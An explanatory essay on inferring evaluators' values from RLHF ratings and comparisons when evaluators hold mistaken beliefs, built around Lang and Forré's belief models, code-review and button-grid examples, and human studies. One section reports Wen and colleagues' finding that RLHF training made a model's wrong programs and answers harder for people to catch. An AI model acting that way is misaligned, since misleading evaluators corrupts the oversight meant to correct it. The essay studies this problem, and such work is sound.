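|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's beliefs are correct | 0 | −5 |
| The evaluator missed the hidden flaw | Undetermined | −10 |

The fitted rewards are now off by 5 points on both flawed blocks, which is at least a sign of trouble. But a developer who expects noisy ratings could blame the error on chance and collect more ratings.

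More ratings would not fix this. If the evaluator notices a fraction p of the vulnerabilities, the least-squares estimate of the reward for a vulnerability approaches −10p as ratings accumulate. The estimate for syntax errors stays at −2, because the evaluator always sees them. If p is below 0.2, a vulnerability would seem less serious than a syntax error. The harder a fault is to spot, the more this developer underestimates how much the evaluator minds it.

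The developer could also discard the hidden-flaw rating, since the other four blocks are enough to determine every reward. Lang and Forré mention a version of this idea, in which people see only behaviour that they can evaluate correctly. The developer then doesn't have to model mistaken beliefs, but still has to know which ratings to discard.

Discarding the rating also wastes information. An evaluator who misses the flaw believes they are rating a single working function, so their rating measures r₄ directly. If the ratings have independent errors with standard deviation s, the estimate of r₁ has an error of √11 × s ≈ 3.3s without this rating. Including it, with the correct values for the evaluator's believed strengths, reduces the error to about 1.4s.

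### How often evaluators miss errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approve wrong code. They further trained a small code-writing model with RLHF, using a reward meant to imitate how people check programs. Ten students with Python experience then judged whether programs the model wrote before and after this training were correct. The students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

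Before the training, the students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs, and afterwards 47.9%. If evaluators missed vulnerabilities at these rates, the developer who assumes correct beliefs would put the reward for vulnerabilities at −7.0 before training and −5.2 after it, instead of −10. (This is only an illustration, since a wrong program need not be an insecure one.)

The students worked at least as hard on the programs from after the training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated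 control flow, so the students depended more on their tests.

The same paper reports a larger effect for questions about long stories, where 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never saw the story. A model trained this way could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained, and made other changes, including using a newer base model, training raised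 accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the two story setups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. For programming, they found that the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. The original team stands by its claim in a reply included there, saying that cutting off long inputs is common in practice and that it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it.

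The dispute is about whether ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to spot. It has less bearing on the 29.6%, which describes how people judged programs from a model before it had gone through RLHF. With only ten evaluators, that figure is imprecise, but experienced programmers still missed a good share of the errors in code that no one had optimised to fool them.

A later experiment tracked evaluators' beliefs directly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each question's two possible answers, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then estimated the probabilities again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions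 correctly beforehand.

Talking to the model raised the probability people gave to its answer from 0.53 to 0.81. Their probabilities shifted less when the model was wrong. The average shift would take someone from 50% to about 82% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong. But their final accuracy was 0.71, lower than the 0.75 they would have reached by accepting the model's answer every time.

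Of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, participants answered 72 correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model happened to argue for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or worked out the answer from them. By this count, participants overcame the model's error by their own efforts on about a fifth of the 192 questions.

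Extra checking did not solve the problem in Recchia and colleagues' second study. Participants researched GPT-4's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the first study, however, participants who read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

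This fits poorly with a belief model in which believed strengths depend only on the observation. The participants probably relied on both the model's output and the information that the model was usually right. In code review, an evaluator might miss a flaw in a trusted system's code but notice the same flaw in a trainee's. A developer can include the evaluator's information about the author in the observation, but then has to know the believed strengths for every combination of code and author.

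### Missed it, or doesn't mind it?

So far, the developer has known which flaw the evaluator missed. Without that knowledge, a rating of 4 for the hidden-flaw block has two explanations:

| Explanation | Believed strengths | Reward for vulnerabilities | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the flaw and hates flaws | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −10 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Saw the flaw and doesn't mind | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

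The rating depends only on the product of belief and reward, and the product is zero in both rows. But the block's true return is −6 in the first row and 4 in the second.

Under some assumptions, the developer can use the obvious-flaw block to work out whether the evaluator missed the hidden flaw. Suppose that the evaluator either sees a vulnerability or doesn't, gets everything else right, and has the same feature rewards throughout. A rating of −6 for the obvious-flaw block then means that the evaluator saw that flaw and values it at −10. With that reward, an evaluator who had seen the hidden flaw would have rated its block −6 too, so the evaluator must have missed it.

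If the evaluator might also be wrong about other features, both explanations are possible again. An evaluator who doesn't mind vulnerabilities would rate the obvious-flaw block −6 if they mistakenly counted five syntax errors in it, since 5 × (−2) + 4 = −6. The two flaws might also be of different kinds, one of which the evaluator considers harmless. In that case, "vulnerability" should have been two features, and we can infer the reward for only one of them from the rating of the obvious-flaw block.

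In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result of this kind about behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Even perfect observation of the person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

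Ratings are a kind of behaviour, and beliefs can play the part of the planner. Pick any list of feature rewards that isn't all zeros, choose a feature with a non-zero reward, and set its believed strength in each block to the rating divided by that reward. All the ratings now fit. For example, an evaluator who cares only about simplicity, at 1 point per unit, would give the five ratings above after seeing 2, 5, 2, 4 and −6 units of simplicity in the blocks. (Lang and Forré's general theory allows negative strengths.)

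Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude absurd beliefs like these. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Some silly explanations are hardly any longer, such as that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that a sensible explanation is longer because it also has to describe the person's biases in detail. For every explanation, there is also another of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

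Applied to code review, the first silly explanation is that the evaluator noticed everything and each rating is the true return. This explanation is simpler than an account of which flaws the evaluator misses and why, and it gives the hidden-flaw block a return of 4. A developer who chose the simplest explanation of the first four ratings would therefore conclude that vulnerabilities don't matter.

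Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the developer needs what they call normative assumptions, which concern the person's planner or reward function and can't come from observation alone. Lang and Forré make a very strong assumption of this kind by taking the belief model as known. Their recovery theorem is compatible with the impossibility result because the theorem applies only once someone has supplied the beliefs. The assumptions about the obvious-flaw block were weaker but still enough for five blocks of code. The impossibility result covers the case where the planner could be anything, so partial knowledge of the evaluator may still help a great deal in inferring what they value.

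Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, created a real case where a difference in belief could be mistaken for a difference in values. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, each pair showing one faster and one more cautious drive. All the driving was legal. Before comparing the clips, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Each group had 46 people in the final analysis.

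People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you pick one person at random from each of these groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the more cautious average. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

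A developer who had only these choices might conclude that one group cares more about safety. Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about what the car would do next, since fast driving is riskier if the car is likely to make mistakes. When they asked participants which skills the car should learn, those who had seen the crash wrote less favourably about its abilities. This is good evidence that the videos changed beliefs. But watching a crash might also make people more averse to risk for a while, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect may differ for ordinary feedback.

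### Finding out what the evaluator believed

The most direct way to separate belief from value is to ask evaluators whether they think the code contains a vulnerability. If an evaluator rates the hidden-flaw block at 4 and reports no vulnerability, the developer can set the believed strength of the vulnerability to 0. If the evaluator reports a vulnerability and still rates the block at 4, the rating means that they don't mind the flaw.

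The answers are only useful if people have a reason to give their real probabilities. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators how confident they were that each program was correct. For programming, they paid $9 for a correct judgement and $1 for a wrong one at 100% confidence, and $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. Someone who is really 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = $5.80 from claiming certainty, but only 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = $3.20 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage answers of 50%, and warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. A developer who wants believed strengths should use a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which people expect to earn the most by stating what they think.

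Interpreting even honest answers requires an assumption, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's assessments of their own values and rationality change with details as small as the order of the questions. Asking about a belief can also change it. An evaluator asked whether a block contains a vulnerability will probably go back and look for one, so the answer may describe a more careful reading than the one behind the rating. Collecting the rating first would be safer.

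A developer can also plant vulnerabilities to measure how often evaluators find them. If evaluators find half, the developer can use a believed strength of 0.5 for every vulnerable block without knowing which flaws the evaluators missed. For the two flawed blocks above, the average rating of −1 then gives 0.5r₁ + 4 = −1, so r₁ = −10, which is the correct value.

This correction is accurate only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the natural ones. If evaluators find 80% of the planted flaws but only half of the natural ones, the estimate is −5 ÷ 0.8 = −6.25. A result from Wen and colleagues suggests that the difference can be large, at least for automatic detectors. They tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little or no better than chance on their own model, whose errors nobody had planted.

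Dandekar and colleagues planted obvious faults to screen out inattentive participants. Two of their pairs compared normal driving with a car that hit a guardrail or ran a red light, and they dropped participants who didn't strongly prefer the normal driving with extreme confidence. After this and other checks, 146 of the 259 participants remained. Removing inattentive people makes sense in an experiment, but a developer who wants to model evaluators' mistakes would lose the data from people who make them, and the remaining evaluators would seem more observant than those who supply ordinary feedback.

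A planted flaw can reveal both the evaluator's belief and the value they place on the flaw if they rate the same block twice. After the first rating, the developer points out the vulnerability and asks for a second rating. A drop from 4 to −6 means the evaluator had missed the flaw and values it at −10. An unchanged rating suggests the evaluator doesn't mind it. Some evaluators may lower their rating just because the developer seems to consider the flaw important. To check for this, it would help to point out harmless details in other blocks and see whether those ratings also fall.

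## A button press seen from one side: replacing an unknown belief model with a known one

In the code review case, the developer knew that the evaluator cared about exactly four features. Nobody has such a list for a real person. A reviewer might also care about variable names, licences, or how closely the code resembles their own, and might not be able to name everything they care about. Lang and Forré concede that developers lack this list, so they ask when a developer can replace the evaluator's belief model with a different one that the developer can write down.

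They require the known model to cover the evaluator's, meaning that for every list of feature rewards in the evaluator's allowed set, the known model allows some list that gives every trajectory the same return and every observation the same rating. The two models can have different features, and different numbers of them, but a single list in the known model has to match both the returns and the ratings.

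### What a covering model guarantees

Lang and Forré prove that replacing the evaluator's model with a known model that covers it never reduces the ambiguity. They also prove that if the known model is complete, every allowed list in it that fits the ratings gives the true return function.

For the first result, suppose a change to the evaluator's feature rewards leaves all ratings the same but changes the returns by some amounts. Because the known model covers the evaluator's, it allows a change with the same effects, so those amounts belong to its ambiguity too. For the second result, covering means that some list of feature rewards in the known model gives the same ratings and returns as the evaluator's actual list. If the known model is complete, all its allowed lists that fit the ratings give the same returns, so they all give the true returns.

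The developer never has to find out what the evaluator's features are, but does need some reason to believe that the model covers the evaluator's feature list without having seen it. If none of the lists the model allows fits the ratings, that belief is wrong, but a perfect fit doesn't prove it right.

### A hand, a button and a hidden row

Lang and Forré's example is a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button. Each can be in any of the four cells, which makes sixteen states. The hand can move left, right, up or down, or press. Moving into a wall does nothing. The hand starts diagonally opposite the button and takes three actions. A press earns 1 if the hand is on the button and 0 otherwise. The hand needs one sideways move and one vertical move to reach the button, which leaves time for only one successful press.

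The evaluator watches from below and sees which columns the hand and the button are in, but not which rows. They can tell when the hand presses or changes columns. Otherwise, it seems to pause. In the first step, three actions could look like a pause: moving into the side wall, moving into the top or bottom wall, or moving into the button's row. The evaluator considers them equally likely, so they think there is a one in three chance that the hand has moved.

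Suppose the hand starts at the bottom left and the button is at the top right. If the hand moves up, moves right and presses, the return is 1. If it bumps into the left wall, moves right and presses, it ends up below the button and the return is 0. From below, both trajectories look like a pause, a move to the right and a press. The evaluator gives both a rating of 1/3, the highest any behaviour in this grid can get.

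A developer who treats ratings as returns would value both trajectories at 1/3 and have no reason to train the hand to find the button. That developer's belief model is complete, since each return is simply a rating, but it doesn't cover the evaluator's belief model, and completeness doesn't help without that.

### Three models of the same evaluator

The evaluator in the example treats two situations as the same if a rotation or reflection of the grid turns one into the other. The sixteen states then fall into three kinds: the hand is on the button (four states), next to it (eight) or diagonal to it (four). Lang and Forré compare three belief models, here called merged, symmetric and unrestricted. In all three, the developer knows in advance that only presses can earn a reward, a prior constraint like the one on scary stories.

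| Model | Features | Rewards allowed for presses | Unknown rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 11 kinds of state and action | Any | 3 |
| Symmetric | 80 pairs of state and action | Equal for rotated or reflected states | 3 |
| Unrestricted | 80 pairs of state and action | Any | 16 |

The merged model is the evaluator's own, while the symmetric model is the one the developer can write down. The symmetric model uses the grid's ordinary states and actions, so the developer needs to know only that orientation makes no difference to the evaluator's values, not how the evaluator groups those states and actions. It covers the merged model because the developer can give each of the 80 pairs the reward of its kind. The merged model also covers the symmetric one, so the two have the same ambiguity.

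Reinforcement learning researchers already use symmetry as prior knowledge. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where the response to a pole falling right should mirror the response to one falling left. They built such symmetries into neural networks, so that what a network learns in one situation also applies to its mirror image. These networks learned faster than ordinary ones on the cart and pole, a grid world and the video game Pong.

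Their definition of a symmetric task requires that the transformation change neither the rewards nor the way actions change the state. In Lang and Forré's grid, the developer can check the second requirement by reading the rules of movement. The first concerns the evaluator's values, which the developer is trying to find out, so here the developer can only assume that it holds.

### Three ratings for three rewards

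The reward for pressing is d when the hand is diagonal to the button, n when next to it and o when on it. Three observations are enough to determine these rewards.

| What the evaluator sees | Believed presses (diagonal, next to, on) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three presses | 3, 0, 0 | 3d = 0 |
| Pause, press, press | 4/3, 2/3, 0 | (4/3)d + (2/3)n = 0 |
| Pause, sideways move, press | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | (2/3)n + (1/3)o = 1/3 |

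If the hand presses three times, it never leaves its starting cell, so the evaluator knows that all three presses were diagonal to the button. The rating of 0 gives d = 0.

If the hand seems to pause and then presses twice, the evaluator thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is still diagonal to the button. The expected number of presses is therefore 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 from the diagonal position and 2/3 from next to the button. Since d = 0, the rating gives n = 0.

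In the last observation, the sideways move takes the hand into the button's column. The hand is now on the button if the pause was a vertical move, or above or below it if the pause was a bump into a wall. From the rating of 1/3, the developer infers that o = 1. This recovers the true return function, although the evaluator was never sure that any press they saw had hit the button.

The symmetric model gives the same result. The developer adds up the believed strengths of all the presses that must have equal rewards and gets the same three equations.

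### A mirror-image reward

The unrestricted model also covers the evaluator's model, but it isn't complete. For example, one reward function gives +1 for pressing when the hand is at the top left and the button at the top right, −1 for pressing when they are at the bottom left and bottom right, and 0 for everything else. Every trajectory looks the same from below as its upside-down version, and the evaluator considers the two equally likely. The two presses therefore have equal believed strengths in every observation, and their rewards cancel. Adding any multiple of this reward function to the true one leaves every rating unchanged.

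The sixteen unknown rewards form eight such pairs. The ratings determine the average of each pair but say nothing about the difference within it.

This could ruin the training. Suppose the developer infers the true reward function plus five times the mirror-image one. If the hand starts at the bottom left and the button is at the top right, the best behaviour is to move up, move right and press, for a return of 1. But under the inferred reward function, moving up and pressing twice beside the button is better, with a return of 10, though its true return is 0. The evaluator would also rate it 0, and that rating fits the inferred reward function perfectly, because the evaluator thinks the hand could equally well be in the bottom row.

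### Translating one list of features into another

To show that one model covers another, Lang and Forré look for a linear translation, which calculates the strength of each of the evaluator's features as a weighted sum of the strengths in the known model, with fixed weights. The same translation must turn the known model's true strengths into the evaluator's true strengths, and the known model's believed strengths into the evaluator's believed strengths.

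For example, suppose an evaluator watching a robot cares about grasps, at 10 points each, and about mess, at −4 per unit. The developer doesn't know this, but keeps track of left-hand grasps, right-hand grasps, knocks and dropped objects. If the evaluator thinks a dropped object makes twice as much mess as a knock, the translation is:

- grasps = left-hand grasps + right-hand grasps
- mess = knocks + 2 × drops

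The feature rewards translate in the opposite direction. The developer's four features have rewards of 10, 10, −4 and −8, because each is worth what it contributes to grasps and mess. With these rewards, a trajectory with one right-hand grasp, two knocks and one drop has a return of 10 − 8 − 8 = −6. In the evaluator's terms, the trajectory has one grasp and four units of mess, for the same return of 10 − 16 = −6.

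If the evaluator doesn't see the drop, they believe there was one grasp and two units of mess, so they rate the clip 10 − 8 = 2. The translation works for this clip if the developer's model also has a believed strength of 0 for drops. If the developer assumes that the evaluator saw the drop, the translated beliefs contain four units of mess instead of two, and the predicted rating is −6, even though the two lists of features still correspond.

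A translation may exist in only one direction. If the developer's list contains only grasps and mess, it can't cover an evaluator who prefers right-hand grasps, because the total number of grasps doesn't determine how many were right-handed. In the grid, the translation goes from 80 features to 11 by adding the strengths of all pairs that are rotations or reflections of one another.

The theorem requires only that a translation exists, so the developer doesn't have to find it. The converse, that covering implies a translation exists, holds if the evaluator's model allows every list of feature rewards.

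The known model must also allow the translated feature rewards, a condition Lang and Forré leave out when they state the theorem. Their own grid shows why the condition is needed. The symmetric and unrestricted models have the same features and beliefs, so the strengths translate unchanged. But the symmetric model doesn't cover the unrestricted one, because it excludes most of that model's rewards.

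### The developer still needs the evaluator's beliefs

All three models of the grid use the evaluator's actual probabilities. The developer doesn't need the evaluator's list of features, but still has to know that the evaluator considers three explanations of a pause and thinks they are equally likely.

Suppose the evaluator instead assumes that the hand never bumps into a wall. After a pause, a sideways move and a press, they are sure that the hand pressed the button, so they rate this 1 instead of 1/3. A developer who still assumes equal probabilities infers o = 3. Tripling the only non-zero reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so this error is harmless on its own. But if the evaluator also valued a press next to the button at −1, they would rate a pause followed by two presses −2. From the three observations, the developer would infer n = −3 and o = 9, and conclude that one successful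 press makes up for three misplaced ones, when it makes up for only one.

The evaluator may also change their beliefs with experience, for instance by learning over many clips that the hand rarely hits a wall. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from uncertain or error-prone people assume that a person's way of acting stays the same over time. The linear feature model makes a similar assumption by giving each observation a single list of believed strengths.

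### If the evaluator does care about orientation

The symmetric model works because the evaluator doesn't care about orientation. Suppose instead that they value pressing the button at 3 when it is in the top row and at −1 when it is in the bottom row. From below, they can't tell the rows apart, so a press that hits the button has an expected value of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Their ratings therefore all match those of an evaluator who values every successful press at 1.

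The symmetric model fits these ratings perfectly, and the developer concludes that the hand should always press the button. In half the starting positions, the button is in the bottom row and pressing it has a true return of −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

If the evaluator's preference depended on the column, the developer would notice. Suppose a successful press is worth 3 in the left column and −1 in the right. The evaluator can see the columns, so they give a rating of 1 to a pause, a sideways move and a press if the button is on the left, and −1/3 if it is on the right. The symmetric model requires these two ratings to be equal, so no allowed list of rewards fits them.

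As with the constraint on scary stories, we can't use the ratings to test the assumption about rows. The simplest test would be to show the evaluator a few clips from the side, where the rows are visible.

A slightly wrong assumption does little harm in this grid. If a successful press is worth 1.1 in the top row and 0.9 in the bottom row, the symmetric model gives 1 for both and is off by 0.1. Lang and Forré's theorem requires exact covering, and they leave a theory of approximate covering to future work.

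### Wider models and their ambiguity

A developer who is unsure what the evaluator cares about can use a model that allows for more possibilities. Lang and Forré note that such a model is more likely to cover the truth but can also have more ambiguity.

Two more models of the grid, not in the paper's example, help show how this works. The half-symmetric model requires equal rewards only for states that are upside-down versions of each other, so left and right can differ. The trajectory model gives each trajectory its own feature and reward, and drops the rule that only presses can earn anything. With four starting positions and five possible actions at each of three steps, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 trajectories.

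| Model | Unknown rewards | Left undetermined by ratings | Which evaluators it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3 | 0 | Those who value presses regardless of orientation |
| Half-symmetric | 8 | 0 | Those who value presses regardless of top and bottom |
| Unrestricted | 16 | 8 | Those who value presses in any way, one at a time |
| Trajectory | 500 | 446 | Those with any values at all |

(All four assume that the developer has the evaluator's probabilities right.)

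The trajectory model has so much ambiguity because the evaluator can see only 54 different sequences. There are two possible starting views, and at each of the three steps the hand presses, changes columns or seems to pause, so there are 2 × 3³ = 54 sequences. Even if the evaluator rates all of them, the developer has only 54 equations for 500 unknowns.

Going from the symmetric to the half-symmetric model adds five unknowns but no ambiguity, because the evaluator can see the columns and their ratings determine the new rewards. The unrestricted model adds eight unknowns that depend on the rows, and all eight remain undetermined. A developer should therefore drop the assumptions that the ratings make unnecessary and look for independent evidence for the others.

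A short list of features isn't necessarily easier to obtain. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" could reproduce any evaluator's returns and ratings. The feature's true strength in a trajectory would be the trajectory's return, and its believed strength in an observation would be the rating. But to write down this model, a developer would already have to know the return function. The developer therefore needs features that can be measured without knowing the evaluator's values. For tasks more complex than the grid, Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations.

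## Comparisons in place of ratings

So far, the evaluator has given every observation a number. In RLHF, the evaluator usually sees two items and picks the better one, as OpenAI's evaluators did with their pairs of robot clips. People can do this without knowing how much they value either item. But choices contain less information than ratings, and in the linear feature model this loss can lead a developer to rank trajectories in the wrong order.

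### What choices reveal about ratings

To get from choices to ratings, a developer needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the logistic, or Boltzmann, rule. If the evaluator would rate item A at x and item B at y, the probability that they choose A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + eʸ⁻ˣ).

Two items with equal ratings each win half the time. The flashback story, rated 1, beats the ghost story, rated 0, in 73% of comparisons. The puzzle story, rated 4, beats the flashback story in 95%. So the evaluator sometimes picks the worse item, mostly when the two are close. (Lang and colleagues also multiply the difference by a number that describes how consistently the evaluator chooses. A developer who doesn't know this number gets all the differences wrong by the same factor, which doesn't affect any ranking.)

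A developer can also use the rule in reverse, to work out the difference between two ratings from the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator chooses A with probability p, then x − y = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 73% chance of choosing A means a difference of about 1. But adding the same number to x and y leaves the probability unchanged, so the developer can learn only differences from choices. For example, the developer can learn that the puzzle story is 3 points above the flashback story, the flashback story is 1 above the ghost story, and the ghost story is 3 above the rule-breaking story. The four ratings could be the true ones, (−3, 1, 0, 4), or (−2, 2, 1, 5), or any other list with the same gaps.

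The developer can learn even the size of the gaps only because the evaluator sometimes picks the worse item. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The risk is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the win were worth only 9. An evaluator who always picks the better outcome prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so the developer can't tell whether to take the risk. Under the logistic rule, the two cases differ only slightly, because the evaluator would pick safety over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11 and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9.

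### A constant that reverses a ranking

The unknown constant usually does no harm. Lang and colleagues explain that when evaluators see everything that happened, their choices determine all returns up to one added constant, and that raising every return by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best. In the linear feature model, however, the constant is in the ratings, from which the developer still has to calculate the returns.

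The four stories illustrate the problem. Suppose the developer settles on ratings that are all 1 point too high, which fit the choices perfectly.

| | Correct ratings | Ratings 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred feature rewards | −2, 2, 1, −1 | −3, 1, 0, 1 |
| Return of the rule-breaking story | −3 | −2 |
| Return of the cellar story | −1 | −3 |

The cellar story, which has rule-breaking and a scare but no moral, is really 2 points better than the rule-breaking story, but the raised ratings make it seem 1 point worse.

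This happens because the developer calculates the cellar story's return by multiplying the four ratings by 1, −6, 1 and 2 and adding the results. These coefficients sum to −2, so raising every rating by c changes the cellar story's return by −2c, while the returns of the four rated stories rise by c. Depending on c, the cellar story can end up anywhere in the ranking. If every rating is 2 points too low, the cellar story seems to be the best of the five.

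A convention that looks neutral can also cause a reversal. Suppose the developer sets the average rating to zero. The true average is 0.5, so every rating falls by half a point. The cellar story's return is now 0 and the ghost story's is −0.5, although the evaluator values the cellar story at −1 and the ghost story at 0.

### Balanced belief models

Lang and Forré deal with this by requiring the belief model to be balanced, which means that:

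- the true feature strengths add up to the same non-zero total in every trajectory;
- the believed feature strengths add up to the same non-zero total in every observation;
- the allowed set includes every list that gives all features the same reward.

The two totals can differ. Suppose the true strengths always add up to 2 and the believed strengths to 4. If the developer's ratings are all c too high, one way to fit them is to add c/4 to each of the correct feature rewards. This raises every rating by 4 × c/4 = c. It also raises every return by the same amount, 2 × c/4 = c/2, which is harmless. The third condition ensures that the developer's allowed set contains the list of raised rewards.

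Any other allowed list that fits the raised ratings differs from this one by a member of the kernel, so it adds only the ambiguity that exact ratings would also leave. Lang and Forré prove that, for a balanced model, choices leave the same ambiguity as ratings, plus the constants. If the model is also complete, choices therefore determine the return function up to a constant. Their result about replacing the evaluator's model with a covering one also holds for choices if both models are balanced.

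When the features are transitions, all trajectories have the same length, and the evaluator's beliefs are probabilities, both the actual and the expected feature counts add up to the same total for every trajectory. In the grid with the button, every trajectory has three steps, so its transition counts add up to 3 whatever the hand does. The evaluator's expected counts are averages of such counts, so they also add up to 3. After a pause and two presses, for example, the evaluator expects 4/3 presses diagonal to the button and 2/3 next to it, and the pause accounts for the remaining 1. Discounting changes the total, but by the same amount for every trajectory.

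When people score features freely, the totals can differ because one story can have more of everything than another. The believed strengths add up to 2 in the rule-breaking story and 5 in the puzzle story. The cellar story's true strengths also add up to 2, but the difference in totals still affects the cellar story's return because the developer calculates it from the puzzle story's rating.

Trajectories of different lengths cause the same problem. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the developer's estimate of the reward is 2 too high at every step, each step seems to give a reward of 1, so the best plan is to avoid the goal forever. If evaluators judge clips by their total reward, comparing clips of equal length can't expose the error, because it raises both totals by the same amount. Knox and colleagues suggest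 that this may be partly why researchers so often make all episodes the same length.

### Fixing the constant with an anchor

If the model isn't balanced, the developer can determine the constant with an anchor, an item whose rating they already know. A plain story in which the evaluator finds none of the four features has a rating of 0, whatever the feature rewards are. If the evaluator chooses the rule-breaking story over the plain one in about 5% of comparisons, its rating is −3, and the other ratings follow from the differences. In the grid, any clip without a press can be the anchor, because the developer knows that only presses earn a reward. The evaluator would choose a clip with a pause, a sideways move and a press, rated 1/3, over one without a press 58% of the time.

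This works only if the list of features is complete. Suppose the evaluator finds plain stories dull and would rate them −1. The developer assumes 0, so the other ratings all come out 1 point too high, and the cellar story falls below the rule-breaking one, as in the table. If the evaluator instead takes a point off every story for the time it takes to read, the plain story is also worth −1, but the error is harmless because the developer overestimates every return by the same 1 point. Either kind of evaluator could make the same choices.

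Prior constraints can also fix the constant. A developer who knows that the rewards for scariness and moral lessons add up to 0 also knows that the ghost story's rating is 0. Choices among the four stories then determine every return exactly. The model isn't balanced, because the constraint rules out most lists that give every feature the same reward, so balance is sufficient but not necessary for determining the returns. If the constraint is wrong, every inferred rating is off by the same amount. For an evaluator who values scariness at −3, the ghost story is really worth −4, and the developer would set all four ratings 4 points too high.

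The developer could instead ask the evaluator to rate one story directly as an anchor. If that rating is too high, the gap between the cellar and rule-breaking stories shrinks by three times the error, so an error of more than two-thirds of a point reverses their order. It would be safer to use two or more anchors and check that the difference between their ratings agrees with the evaluator's choices between them.

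### What do people compare?

All of this assumes that the logistic rule is correct. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that it is false in practice. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model.

Small departures from the rule can greatly change the inferred rewards when the stories are nearly redundant. Suppose the evaluator isn't paying attention in a tenth of the comparisons and picks at random in those. The puzzle story then beats the ghost story 93% of the time instead of 98%, and the developer infers a difference of 2.6 instead of 4. If the developer compares each story with the ghost story and knows that its rating is 0, the inferred feature rewards are about (−2.3, 0.9, 0, 0), which no longer show the evaluator's liking for scares or dislike of moral lessons.

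A developer also has to know what people compare when they choose between clips. Most RLHF researchers assume that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is the best total reward achievable from its start, minus the sum of the reward earned in the clip and the best total reward still achievable from its end.

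For example, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips start five steps from the goal. In one, the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2. But the best possible total from the start is −5, and the first agent can still achieve it, so its regret is 0. The second agent is now seven steps from the goal and can achieve only −2 − 7 = −9, so its regret is 4. People who choose by total reward would have no preference between the clips, while people who choose by regret would tend to prefer the first.

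Knox and colleagues tested the two rules with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants first learned what everything was worth, such as 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret predicted individual choices better than total reward did, but neither rule predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means the typical probability given to the choice a person made was about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively.

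The difference still affected what an algorithm could learn from small sets of choices. Rewards inferred under the regret rule led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those inferred under the other rule. With large sets, both rules led to near-optimal behaviour.

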